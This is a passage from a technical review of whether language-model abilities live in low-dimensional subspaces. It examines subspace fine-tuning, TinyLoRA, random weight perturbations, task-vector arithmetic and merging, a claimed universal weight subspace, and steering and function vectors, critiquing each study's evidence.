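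The quality of the fully trained model used for comparison can matter even more. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, about 6,000 dimensions at first seemed enough to match full training on CIFAR10. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the full model with settings closer to those of the subspace runs. This lowered its loss, and none of the subspace sizes they had originally tested was large enough to reach the new target.

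They also fine-tuned one small pretrained language model, bert-tiny, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With its embeddings (the parameters that convert tokens to activations) frozen, the model has 413,314 adjustable parameters. Fine-tuning needed 1,792 or 2,560 dimensions, depending on the random matrix, which is about 0.5% of that total. Two small image classifiers trained from scratch needed 14% to 32% of their parameters. Pretraining could explain the difference, but the models, data and success criteria also differed, and Cheng and colleagues warn against generalizing from bert-tiny to large language models.

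### Subspaces from a training run

Zhang and colleagues thought that random directions were wasteful and that fine-tuning would reveal a more compact subspace for each task. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on eight language-understanding tasks, usually saving the weights after each of 32 passes through the data. For each of the model's 12 layers, they stacked the saved weights as the rows of a matrix and used SVD to find 32 directions that span the rows. (For MNLI, the largest dataset, they used 64.) They then started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it, letting each layer move only along its own directions.

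| How the layers could change | BERT-base, average score | RoBERTa-base, average score |
|---|---|---|
| In every direction | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| In the subspace from the first run | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| In a random subspace of the same size | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| Not at all | 69.8 | 57.0 |

The embeddings and the final classifier remained fully trainable, so these models adjusted millions of parameters besides the few hundred inside the layers. The bottom row shows the results of training only the embeddings and classifier. Measured from that baseline, the subspace from the first run recovered more than 90% of the gain from training the layers, while a random subspace recovered 22% for BERT and 50% for RoBERTa.

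The gap is large because the first run had already solved the task, and a subspace built from its saved weights contains that solution or comes very close to it. As noted earlier, even one dimension is enough if the researcher may choose it after training. The experiment confirms that a second run can reach a known solution. It doesn't establish that the task could only have been solved in that subspace, or that another run would have produced the same one.

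Transfer between tasks is a better test, because a subspace from one task doesn't contain the solution to another. Zhang and colleagues found that subspaces from other tasks generally did better than random ones. They also built a shared subspace with eight directions per layer, using one saved copy of the weights per task. BERT averaged 82.5 in this subspace. When they left out the copy from the task they were testing, it averaged 76.5 in the remaining seven directions, compared with 70.8 in eight random ones.

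Directions from other tasks provided more than half of the gain from training the layers of both BERT and RoBERTa. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 75.2 with the seven directions from other tasks and 66.9 with full fine-tuning. This may be because one of the seven came from MNLI, which tests the same skill with far more data. However, RoBERTa did worse on RTE with directions from other tasks than with full fine-tuning.

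These results are evidence against distinctness, at least for the eight tasks, which all involve classifying or comparing sentences. They also suggest that fine-tuning runs share some structure that random directions lack. That structure could be linguistic, or a change that every fine-tuning run makes to these models.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what they call "outlier dimensions", which are individual weights, not directions of the subspace, that changed unusually much during training in the subspace. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.3% of the layers' weights, reduced BERT's score to 68.4% on MRPC, the same as always answering "yes", and to 51% on film reviews, where guessing gives about 50%. Full fine-tuning did not restore its performance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

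These weights are clearly important, but they probably aren't specific to one task. Many of them are in the layers' normalization steps, which rescale the activations for every input, and scores collapsed on all eight tasks. To show that such weights are specific to paraphrase, one would have to remove those found on MRPC and check that the model could still classify film reviews. The experiment also doesn't show whether the 32-dimensional subspace is necessary, since Zhang and colleagues didn't remove it.

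### Thirteen parameters

The smallest subspace in this literature comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the two leading singular directions of W and their singular values. Each Pᵢ is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices share the same ones, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

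TinyLoRA fixes everything except the numbers it trains, and the weights depend linearly on those numbers. Unlike LoRA, it therefore keeps the model inside a true subspace, which has 13 dimensions out of 7.6 billion in the best-known experiment. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

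| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by pointing, as Thinking Machines did, to how little information a reward carries. They add that nearly all of that information concerns whether the answer was right, whereas supervised training on a worked solution also makes the model learn wording irrelevant to the answer.

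The gain from 76% to 91% may be misleading, though. In another set of the paper's experiments, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the higher baseline from earlier work and don't explain why it differs from the lower one. The difference could come from the prompts or the rules for extracting answers. A mix-up is also possible, since 76.0% is the score they list for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

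If the prompt or the extraction rule is responsible, up to 12 of the 15 points could come from putting answers in the expected format. The reward requires an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets no reward. Training will therefore correct the format along with the arithmetic.

Format on GSM8K can't explain all of the gains, because scores on harder tests rose too. After training on competition problems, the model with 13 trained parameters scored 74.6% on MATH-500, up from 64.6%. Its average over six tests, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. But the untrained scores again come from earlier work, so differences in prompting and scoring could have contributed to these gains.

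Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Thirteen numbers at the precision they used take up 26 bytes, about as much as the sentence "Think before you answer." An update that small can't contain methods for solving word problems, but it could make a model use methods it already has.

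The effect also depends heavily on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to nearly match full fine-tuning.

TinyLoRA builds its subspace from the pretrained weights and random numbers before training on any maths problems, so the choice of subspace doesn't depend on those problems. It uses the leading singular directions of each weight matrix, along which the matrix acts most strongly, so the subspace isn't an unbiased sample of all directions. The result is therefore neither an intrinsic dimension in Li and colleagues' sense nor evidence of a subspace specific to mathematics. Morris and colleagues tested only maths,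 so their results don't show whether the method would work as well for other abilities.

### Improving a model by guessing

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model, without any training steps, and checked whether its scores improved. Each attempt tries one random direction, so the approach can work only if a noticeable share of nearby models are better at the task.

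In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this share grew with model size. The improvements also became more specialized, in that a perturbation's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of experts in different tasks.

To use this, they try up to 5,000 random perturbations on a small set of examples, keep the 50 best, and have the resulting models vote on each new question. In most of their tests, this matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods with the same training computation. Using only the single best perturbation was much less effective.

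They explain this by citing other work suggesting that only a few directions matter for each task. If a score depended only on movement along a single direction, about half of all random perturbations would move the model the right way, however many other dimensions there were. A dense thicket is therefore compatible with the low-dimensional hypothesis, but also with many unrelated routes to a better score, as on the sphere.

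Gan and Isola checked how much of the improvement came from formatting alone. With a strict answer checker, their method brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from answers the original model had got right but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had previously got wrong. So about three fifths of the newly correct answers were formatting fixes. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting, which makes the same explanation more plausible for TinyLoRA.

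In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens. Each ensemble member uses its own set of random numbers, the same for every question, so it consistently favours some tokens over others. As before, they kept the 50 best members and had them vote.

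The table compares the two methods on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, along with a third that randomly samples answers from the unmodified model and combines them by voting. In Countdown, the model must combine numbers to reach a target, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | Original model | Random weights | Random logits | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
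| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

The weight method chose from 5,000 candidates here and the logit method from only 1,000. When both chose from 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Random logits were significantly better in three cases, all reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three others, all non-reasoning tasks.

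Changing the logits doesn't alter any calculation inside the network, although the tokens selected as a result affect what the model writes next. Most of the improvement can therefore come from generating varied answers, choosing the candidates that do well on examples, and voting, without requiring experts hidden among the nearby weights. For weaker models, choosing the right candidates matters more, and ordinary sampling often falls behind.

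Dufour and colleagues argue that small random changes to the weights affect answers mainly by shifting the logits, though they don't rule out useful structure in the weights. If they are right, a high density of improved models is better evidence about how easily the outputs change than about where an ability is located in parameter space.

### Eliciting an ability and acquiring one

Training can elicit an ability that a model already has or give it a new one. Most of the results above look like elicitation. Choosing the best of 5,000 random perturbations conveys only about 12 bits of information, less than TinyLoRA's 26 bytes. On MATH-500, sampling and voting raised OLMo's score by 14 points without training, so the model must already have been able to find many of the correct answers.

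Pretraining also seems essential. Gan and Isola's method achieves almost nothing on a large network with random weights. They found the same dependence on pretraining in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been pretrained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, random perturbations made it continue a given curve in many different ways, some of them very accurate. Without pretraining, no perturbation brought its predictions close to the correct curve. When the network had trained only on straight lines, it already predicted them almost perfectly, and the perturbations couldn't improve it.

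Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give more direct evidence in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained a single vector for each layer and added it to the layer's activations. Because each vector is the same for every input, the unchanged model has to do all the computation that depends on the question. Averaged over 18 language models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA.

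They conclude that the models already had the abilities and needed only a push in the right direction. They explain neural thickets the same way, saying that random perturbations sometimes provide such a push. Their claim is about activations. Part of the gain may again come from learning what kind of answer a test expects.

If they are right, the number of trained dimensions reflects how much the model has to change, not how complex the ability is, as with LoRA. Intrinsic dimension can therefore fall during pretraining even as the abilities behind a task become more complex.

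Acquiring an ability is harder to isolate, because a pretrained model has seen something relevant to almost any ordinary task. So Gröger and colleagues included two tasks with arbitrary rules that the models could not have learned in pretraining: a letter cipher and a table that assigned a random answer to each word. When they replaced everything a trained LoRA adapter added with its average over many inputs, the adapter kept 92% of its gain on simple instructions, such as repeating the last word, but 74% on the arbitrary rules, the lowest share of any group.

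Even so, a constant vector trained directly on an arbitrary rule did as well as LoRA, because it can store a small table of answers. So a small update that works doesn't prove elicitation. Gröger and colleagues also require the improvement to carry over to inputs the model didn't see in training, where a memorized table can't help. A longer table of random answers would need more storage, however good the pretrained model was, so the number of parameters needed to learn something new depends partly on how much there is to learn.

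## What adding and subtracting task vectors shows

LoRA and random subspaces both limit where training can take the weights. A task vector is the whole change made by fine-tuning without any such limit, treated as a single direction. Adding it to the pretrained model gives the model a skill, and subtracting it often damages that skill while leaving others almost unharmed. Each fine-tuning run yields exactly one vector whatever the skill is like, so these results don't show that the skill itself lies along that direction.

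### Arithmetic with weights

If θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ_A is the same model after fine-tuning on task A, the task vector is

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

The edited model is θ₀ + λτ_A, where λ sets the size of the edit. With λ = 1, this is the fine-tuned model. A negative λ subtracts the vector, and replacing τ_A with τ_A + τ_B is an attempt to combine two skills without further training. A short fine-tuning run moves roughly along the gradient, so task vectors also provide some evidence about gradient space.

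Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its pretrained weights are (1, 1, 1). Task A has the input (1, 0, 0) and the right answer 3, while task B has the input (0, 1, 0) and the right answer 5. The pretrained model predicts 1 for both. Fine-tuning on A gives (3, 1, 1), and fine-tuning on B gives (1, 5, 1), so the task vectors are

- τ_A = (2, 0, 0)
- τ_B = (0, 4, 0)

Adding both task vectors gives (3, 5, 1), which solves both tasks. Subtracting τ_A gives (−1, 1, 1), which predicts −1 for task A and still predicts 1 for task B.

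The tasks interfere with each other when their inputs overlap. Suppose task A has the input (1, 0, 1), task B has (0, 1, 1), and the right answer is 6 for both. Gradient descent changes the two weights that each task uses by equal amounts, so the task vectors are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Adding both gives the weights (3, 3, 5), which predict 8 for both tasks because each run raised w₃ separately. Setting λ to 2/3 happens to correct both predictions exactly. Subtracting τ_A from the original weights also harms task B, whose prediction falls from 2 to 0.

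Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They worked mainly with CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them to text. They fine-tuned CLIP models separately on eight tasks, including recognizing cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. They then subtracted each task vector from the pretrained model, choosing λ on held-out data. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The table gives averages for their largest model.

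| Model | The task in question | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained to raise the loss on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It reduced performance on ImageNet just as much but hardly affected the eight tasks, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

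Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs less, to 1.8%.

Adding two of the image-task vectors to a model gave it, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors had 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separately fine-tuned models.

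### Merging language models

People now use the same arithmetic to merge language models that others have fine-tuned for different purposes. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that adding the vectors for several text tasks to three models from the T5 family gave them 85% to 91% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several merging methods on four families of larger models. Plain addition improved steadily as more fine-tuned models were merged. In three of the four families, merges of four or more models reliably outperformed the best single fine-tuned model. This could mean the merges combined separate skills, since a model with several skills should beat any specialist on an average of many benchmarks. It could also mean the fine-tuned models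 shared some general improvement, which adding them together strengthened.

TIES-Merging drops the smallest entries of each task vector and resolves sign conflicts before combining them. It is designed to reduce interference between the vectors, so it is surprising that the merged models performed about the same as the base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is more favourable to such methods, and reports that merged models keep their skills most consistently when the models are of similar size, the tasks are related and the method accounts for interference. If each ability had its own directions, unrelated tasks should be at least as easy to merge as related ones. That related tasks merge more easily suggests that the directions overlap, and that overlap does less harm when the tasks require similar changes.

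Merging can also fail completely, which researchers call merge collapse. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) divides interference into two parts. Cancellation occurs when the models have changed the same weight by similar amounts in opposite directions, and dispersion is all other interference. Under a simplified model of noise, the disturbance to the base model grows in proportion to λ and to the square root of the interference. A score based on this estimate, with a threshold fixed in advance, correctly predicted the outcome of 12 of 14 further merges.

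Fourteen merges is a small sample, and the result is less impressive if most of the outcomes were easy to predict. But the score uses only the weights, and where interference is measured seems to matter. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) argues that interference measured from a model's outputs does not track collapse.

### From one vector to a subspace

Inferring capability subspaces from task vectors requires assuming that the vector represents the skill, that subtracting it removes the skill, and that other ways of learning the skill change the weights in similar directions.

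A task vector produces the skill when λ = 1, but it can also contain much that the skill doesn't need, such as the style of the training text. Ilharco and colleagues partly separated the two. They wanted a T5 model to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews without using labelled Amazon reviews. They took the vector from training on labelled Yelp reviews, added the vector from learning to predict the text of Amazon reviews, and subtracted the corresponding vector for Yelp text. Accuracy for the medium-sized model rose from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% from training on labelled Amazon reviews. For the largest model, it rose only from 94.8% to 95.2%. So part of a task vector seems to reflect the kind of text used in training rather than the skill the vector is named after.

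The evidence that subtraction removes a skill is weaker than the fall from 64.8% to 19.0% suggests. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that a network of the same design with random weights averages 5.2% on these tasks, so some of the ability still survived. Subtraction also gives the model weights that fine-tuning never produced. In the first toy example, it made the model predict −1, which is further from the right answer than its original prediction. A low score may therefore mean that the edit has pushed the model toward wrong answers while leaving most of the skill intact. Testing this would require trying to retrain the skill.

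Adding and subtracting task vectors has not yet shown whether other fine-tuning runs would produce similar vectors, because each run's vector could work well on its own even if it differed from the rest. We could fine-tune one model on arithmetic 100 times, with different random seeds and problems, and scale each task vector to length 1. If every pair of vectors had a cosine of 0.9, a single direction would hold 90% of their total squared length, but if every pair had a cosine of 0.1, it would take 89 directions to hold that much.

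Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors saved partway through fine-tuning quickly line up with the final one. This shows that a single run is fairly straight, but a second run could be equally straight and go in a different direction. In AlexWortega's maths experiments, changing the loss alone sometimes turned the weight change by nearly a right angle, so the answer may depend on which differences between runs count as irrelevant.

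### Right angles by chance

Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this is why they can be added with little interference. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so this finding doesn't by itself show that each task has its own directions.

The cosine between two random directions in a D-dimensional space is typically about 1/√D. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 0.00001. Two task vectors from such a model with a cosine of 0.05 would look almost perpendicular on a plot, but their cosine would be more than 4,000 times the typical value for random directions. One shared component would produce that cosine if it made up 5% of each vector's squared length and the rest was random. We should expect near-orthogonality when the tasks are unrelated or when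 we know nothing about them, so the informative measurement is how far the cosine is from zero.

In CLIP, the vectors for similar tasks had the largest cosines. These were among two digit-recognition tasks and the traffic-sign task, which also requires reading digits, and between two sets of satellite images. Applying the vector for handwritten digits sometimes improved accuracy on photographs of house numbers. This is good evidence that task vectors carry information about skills, though the tasks that require similar skills here also use similar images.

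Random directions in the full parameter space may also be too easy a baseline. If fine-tuning on any text mostly changed the weights along the same million directions, unrelated task vectors would have typical cosines of about 0.001, a hundred times the figure above. Task vectors from unrelated datasets would make a fairer comparison.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues offer a different explanation for why task vectors can be added. They call it weight disentanglement, and it means that each task vector changes the model's output only for inputs that belong to its own task. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x, then f(x; θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B) must equal

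- f(x; θ₀ + ατ_A) if x belongs to task A
- f(x; θ₀ + βτ_B) if x belongs to task B
- f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither

For small edits, the task vector τ_A leaves an output of task B unchanged if τ_A is at right angles to the gradient of that output. τ_A and τ_B don't need to be at right angles to each other.

For instance, in the first toy model, suppose weight decay (shrinking all the weights a little at each step) reduces w₃ from 1 to 0 in both fine-tuning runs. The vectors become (2, 0, −1) and (0, 4, −1), with a cosine of about 0.11. They still don't interfere, because neither task's input uses w₃. Conversely, orthogonal vectors can interfere. Suppose a model predicts w₁w₂ for two tasks, starts at (1, 1) and should predict 2 for both. If one run raises w₁ to 2 and the other raises w₂ to 2, the changes are orthogonal, but adding both gives a prediction of 4.

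To measure disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding a second task vector changed the model's prediction on the first task's examples, and vice versa. In CLIP, these changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became more common when α and β exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best λ is usually below 1, and why Ilharco and colleagues got worse results from adding vectors when they had fine-tuned with high learning rates.

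The ability to combine task vectors seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller network of the same type from random weights, separately on each of the eight tasks, its average accuracy was 48.5%. After they added the eight task vectors, accuracy was 5.5%, about the same as before training. Ordinary training can therefore produce a working vector for each task even when the vectors can't be combined.

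They also found a way to improve disentanglement. They replaced the model with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights,

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · (gradient of f at θ₀)

and fine-tuned that, a method known as tangent-space fine-tuning. Adding all eight vectors to the largest model then gave an average accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. For the smallest model, subtraction lowered accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0%, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

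*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) attributes the success of tangent-space fine-tuning, and of its own less resource-intensive method, to task vectors that are nearly orthogonal. The two explanations are related. Training the linear approximation with plain gradient descent makes τ_B a combination of the gradients of task B's outputs, so any τ_A that leaves all those outputs unchanged must be orthogonal to τ_B. But a τ_A orthogonal to τ_B can still change some of those outputs, because it can be orthogonal to a combination of gradients without being orthogonal to each of them.

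The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, which is the harder problem for language models. Photographs of cars are easy to separate from handwritten digits, but a word problem in French requires both arithmetic and French, so it can't be assigned to just one of those tasks. Weight disentanglement can therefore make an edit specific to a kind of prompt without making it specific to an ability.

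### One subspace for many models

Task vectors from many models might still share a small subspace. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture share one, largely regardless of their training data and starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B (each trained on a different task), 500 vision transformers (image classifiers), and 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

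They analyzed the adapters' two thin matrices, A and B, separately in each layer. Five hundred adapters of rank 16 give 8,000 vectors for each matrix, one for every row of A or column of B. They subtracted the average vector, ran SVD on the result, and found that 16 or fewer directions in each layer held most of the information.

These directions, however, are in the space of a matrix's rows or columns, not in parameter space. If all the rows of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace, the matrix still has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 free coordinates. An adapter is more restricted. If 16 shared directions are enough for both A and B, then, ignoring the averages, the change to the weight matrix has 16 × 16 = 256 free coordinates, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

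The evidence is less convincing for complete models than for adapters. When lukeplato (2025) posted the paper on the forum Hacker News as *The universal weight subspace hypothesis*, a commenter called modeless objected that the 500 vision transformers were all fine-tuned from one base model, so their similarity was unsurprising. Kaushik and colleagues describe the models as having varied initializations, but many of the names in their list include the same base model's name. The Llama models also come from shared pretrained weights.

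Subtracting the models' average matrix would remove those shared weights and leave mainly the differences between models. Kaushik and colleagues instead subtract one average row from every row of every model, and they acknowledge that this departs from the kind of centring that removes the starting weights. Suppose the pretrained matrix has the rows (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and fine-tuning changes each row by a vector of length 0.1 in an arbitrary direction. The average row is close to (0, 0), so subtracting it removes almost nothing, and the first axis will hold more than 99.9% of the variation whatever the fine-tuned models learned. The steep spectra they report for Llama may therefore reflect the original weights of Llama-3-8B more than the changes made by fine-tuning.

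Adapters don't have this problem, because they contain only changes. Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the subspace preserves performance. They set aside the adapters for nine tasks, found the subspace from other tasks' adapters, and projected the nine onto it. They scored the answers the model gave with the projected adapters using Rouge-L, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer.

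| Adapters used to find the subspace | Rouge-L on the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| No projection | 73.7 |

The score of 72.3 is the paper's strongest evidence for a shared subspace in a language model, since the nine adapters were not used to find that subspace. We would also need Mistral's score without an adapter to know how much of each adapter's benefit survived. The slow improvement is another reason for caution, because fifty adapters supply 800 vectors for each matrix, which should be plenty to locate 16 directions that every task uses. The much lower score suggests that new tasks also use directions that the first fifty rarely used, although noisy estimates could explain some of the gap.

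As a control, Kaushik and colleagues projected adapters onto the leftover directions, and performance was far worse. But the adapters vary less along those directions, so performance would probably have dropped even without a universal subspace. The results also don't settle what the adapters' shared directions mean. Many pairs of A and B give the same weight change BA, and they concede that their analysis describes the stored matrices, not the weight change. If different runs started from the same random A, their adapters would share directions for that reason alone.

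Networks with independent random starting weights would provide a stricter test. Kaushik and colleagues took nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. They reconstructed five of them from directions found in the others, and average accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But the vectors in this study were the individual filters that the network slides across an image. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine numbers, so the shared subspace lies in a nine-dimensional space. On three of the datasets, the reconstructed networks still had about 2.1 million free coefficients. The filters do resemble one another, but that doesn't confine the network to a few directions in parameter space.

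Training inside a shared subspace also worked about as well as ordinary LoRA. RoBERTa-base averaged 84.0 on six language-understanding tasks when training adjusted only its coordinates along directions taken from the other tasks' models, compared with 83.7 for LoRA. But models can also learn such tasks in random subspaces, so this result supports a special shared subspace only if random directions do clearly worse with the same number of trained coefficients.

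If the result for adapters holds up, it supports the claim that fine-tuning needs few dimensions but counts against the claim that each ability has its own subspace. Five hundred tasks can't all have independent directions in a 256-dimensional space, and deleting that space would delete what every adapter had learned in that matrix. The tasks would differ in their coordinates within the shared subspace. Two tasks' directions could still be nearly perpendicular, since two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.06.

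## What steering vectors show

A steering vector changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas a task vector changes its weights. Adding one steering vector at one layer can make a model write more formally or answer each word with its opposite, so a single direction in activation space is sometimes enough to trigger a behaviour. But triggering an ability doesn't show where the model carries it out, and a few directions in activation space can correspond to tens of thousands in weight space.

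### Adding a vector to the activations

To compute a steering vector, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a formal and an informal version of the same request. They run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(formal) − average(informal)

When the model answers a new prompt, researchers replace that layer's activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector for formality. The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the answer toward informality.

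Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the researchers use two requests:

| | Formal | Informal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | (3, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 4) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Second request | (2, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0, 0). The third activation depends mostly on the request, and its differences cancel out in the average. The two differences have a cosine of only 0.45, but the average doesn't show this. Averaging always produces a single vector, however poorly the pairs agree, so the evidence has to come from how the vector changes the model's responses to new prompts.

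Tan and colleagues tested how reliably steering vectors work in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). A vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on many inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as which letter labelled the answer that displayed the behaviour. The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours they failed after reasonable changes in wording.

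Researchers can also train the vectors instead of computing them from pairs. Gröger and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that raised average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tasks by about 12 points. This is also an average, so the effect could vary widely between individual questions.

Tone, persona and refusal are the easiest behaviors to steer, because the model can already produce either alternative and the vector only has to make one more likely. (Researchers first reported that refusal depends on one direction, and later that it depends on several.) A steering vector can't supply the answers to multiplication problems, because the same vector is used for every prompt, while the answer changes from 56 for 7 × 8 to 27 for 3 × 9. At most, it can start a calculation that the model's weights then carry out, which elicits an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

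### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to isolating an ability through steering. It studies prompts that demonstrate a task through examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a language model will usually continue with "short", even though the prompt never mentions opposites.

One experiment averaged the activations at the end of many prompts that gave examples of antonyms, then added the average to the activations for a prompt that contained only a new word. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

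Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. To get a stronger vector, the researchers looked for the heads that carry information about the task. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

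On six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, the function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

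Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure by the language model", and they compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program. The vector can't be doing the task itself. If adding v turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold", and that of "cold" into that of "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. The vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains, as expected if the model's later layers carry out the task.

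Function vectors are weak evidence about the size of an ability, because a vector may only identify which procedure to run, much as a three-letter name in a program can call a function of ten thousand lines. Removing the vector for antonyms might prevent a model from recognizing the task in a list of examples, while leaving it able to produce antonyms when a prompt asks for them directly. The tasks are also simple, mostly mapping one word to another, so the results may not extend to long division or writing a proof.

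### From activations to weights

Even if an ability did depend on a few directions in activation space, its weight gradients could have many more dimensions. Recall that the gradient for a weight matrix is G = e₁x₁ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ, where x_t is the layer's input at token t and e_t is the error vector there. Suppose that every error vector, for every example of the ability, lies in a k-dimensional subspace with basis u₁ to u_k. Each e_t is then a combination c_t1 u₁ + … + c_tk u_k. Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

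G = u₁a₁ᵀ + … + u_k a_kᵀ, where a_i = c_1i x₁ + … + c_Ti x_T

The vectors u₁ to u_k are the same for every example, but a₁ to a_k depend on the text. If the layer's input has n dimensions, each a_i can point in any direction in that n-dimensional space, so the gradients of different examples can span k × n dimensions. With k = 10 and n = 4,096, that is 40,960 dimensions.

A 40,960-dimensional subspace would still be considerable concentration, because it is only 0.24% of the 16.8 million dimensions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. But it is far more than ten directions, and it covers only one matrix. The count falls only if the inputs are restricted too. If they lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, the gradients fit in 10 × 50 = 500 dimensions. A claim about weight gradients therefore needs measurements of both the errors and the inputs, and the input subspace may reflect the wording of the prompts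 more than the ability.

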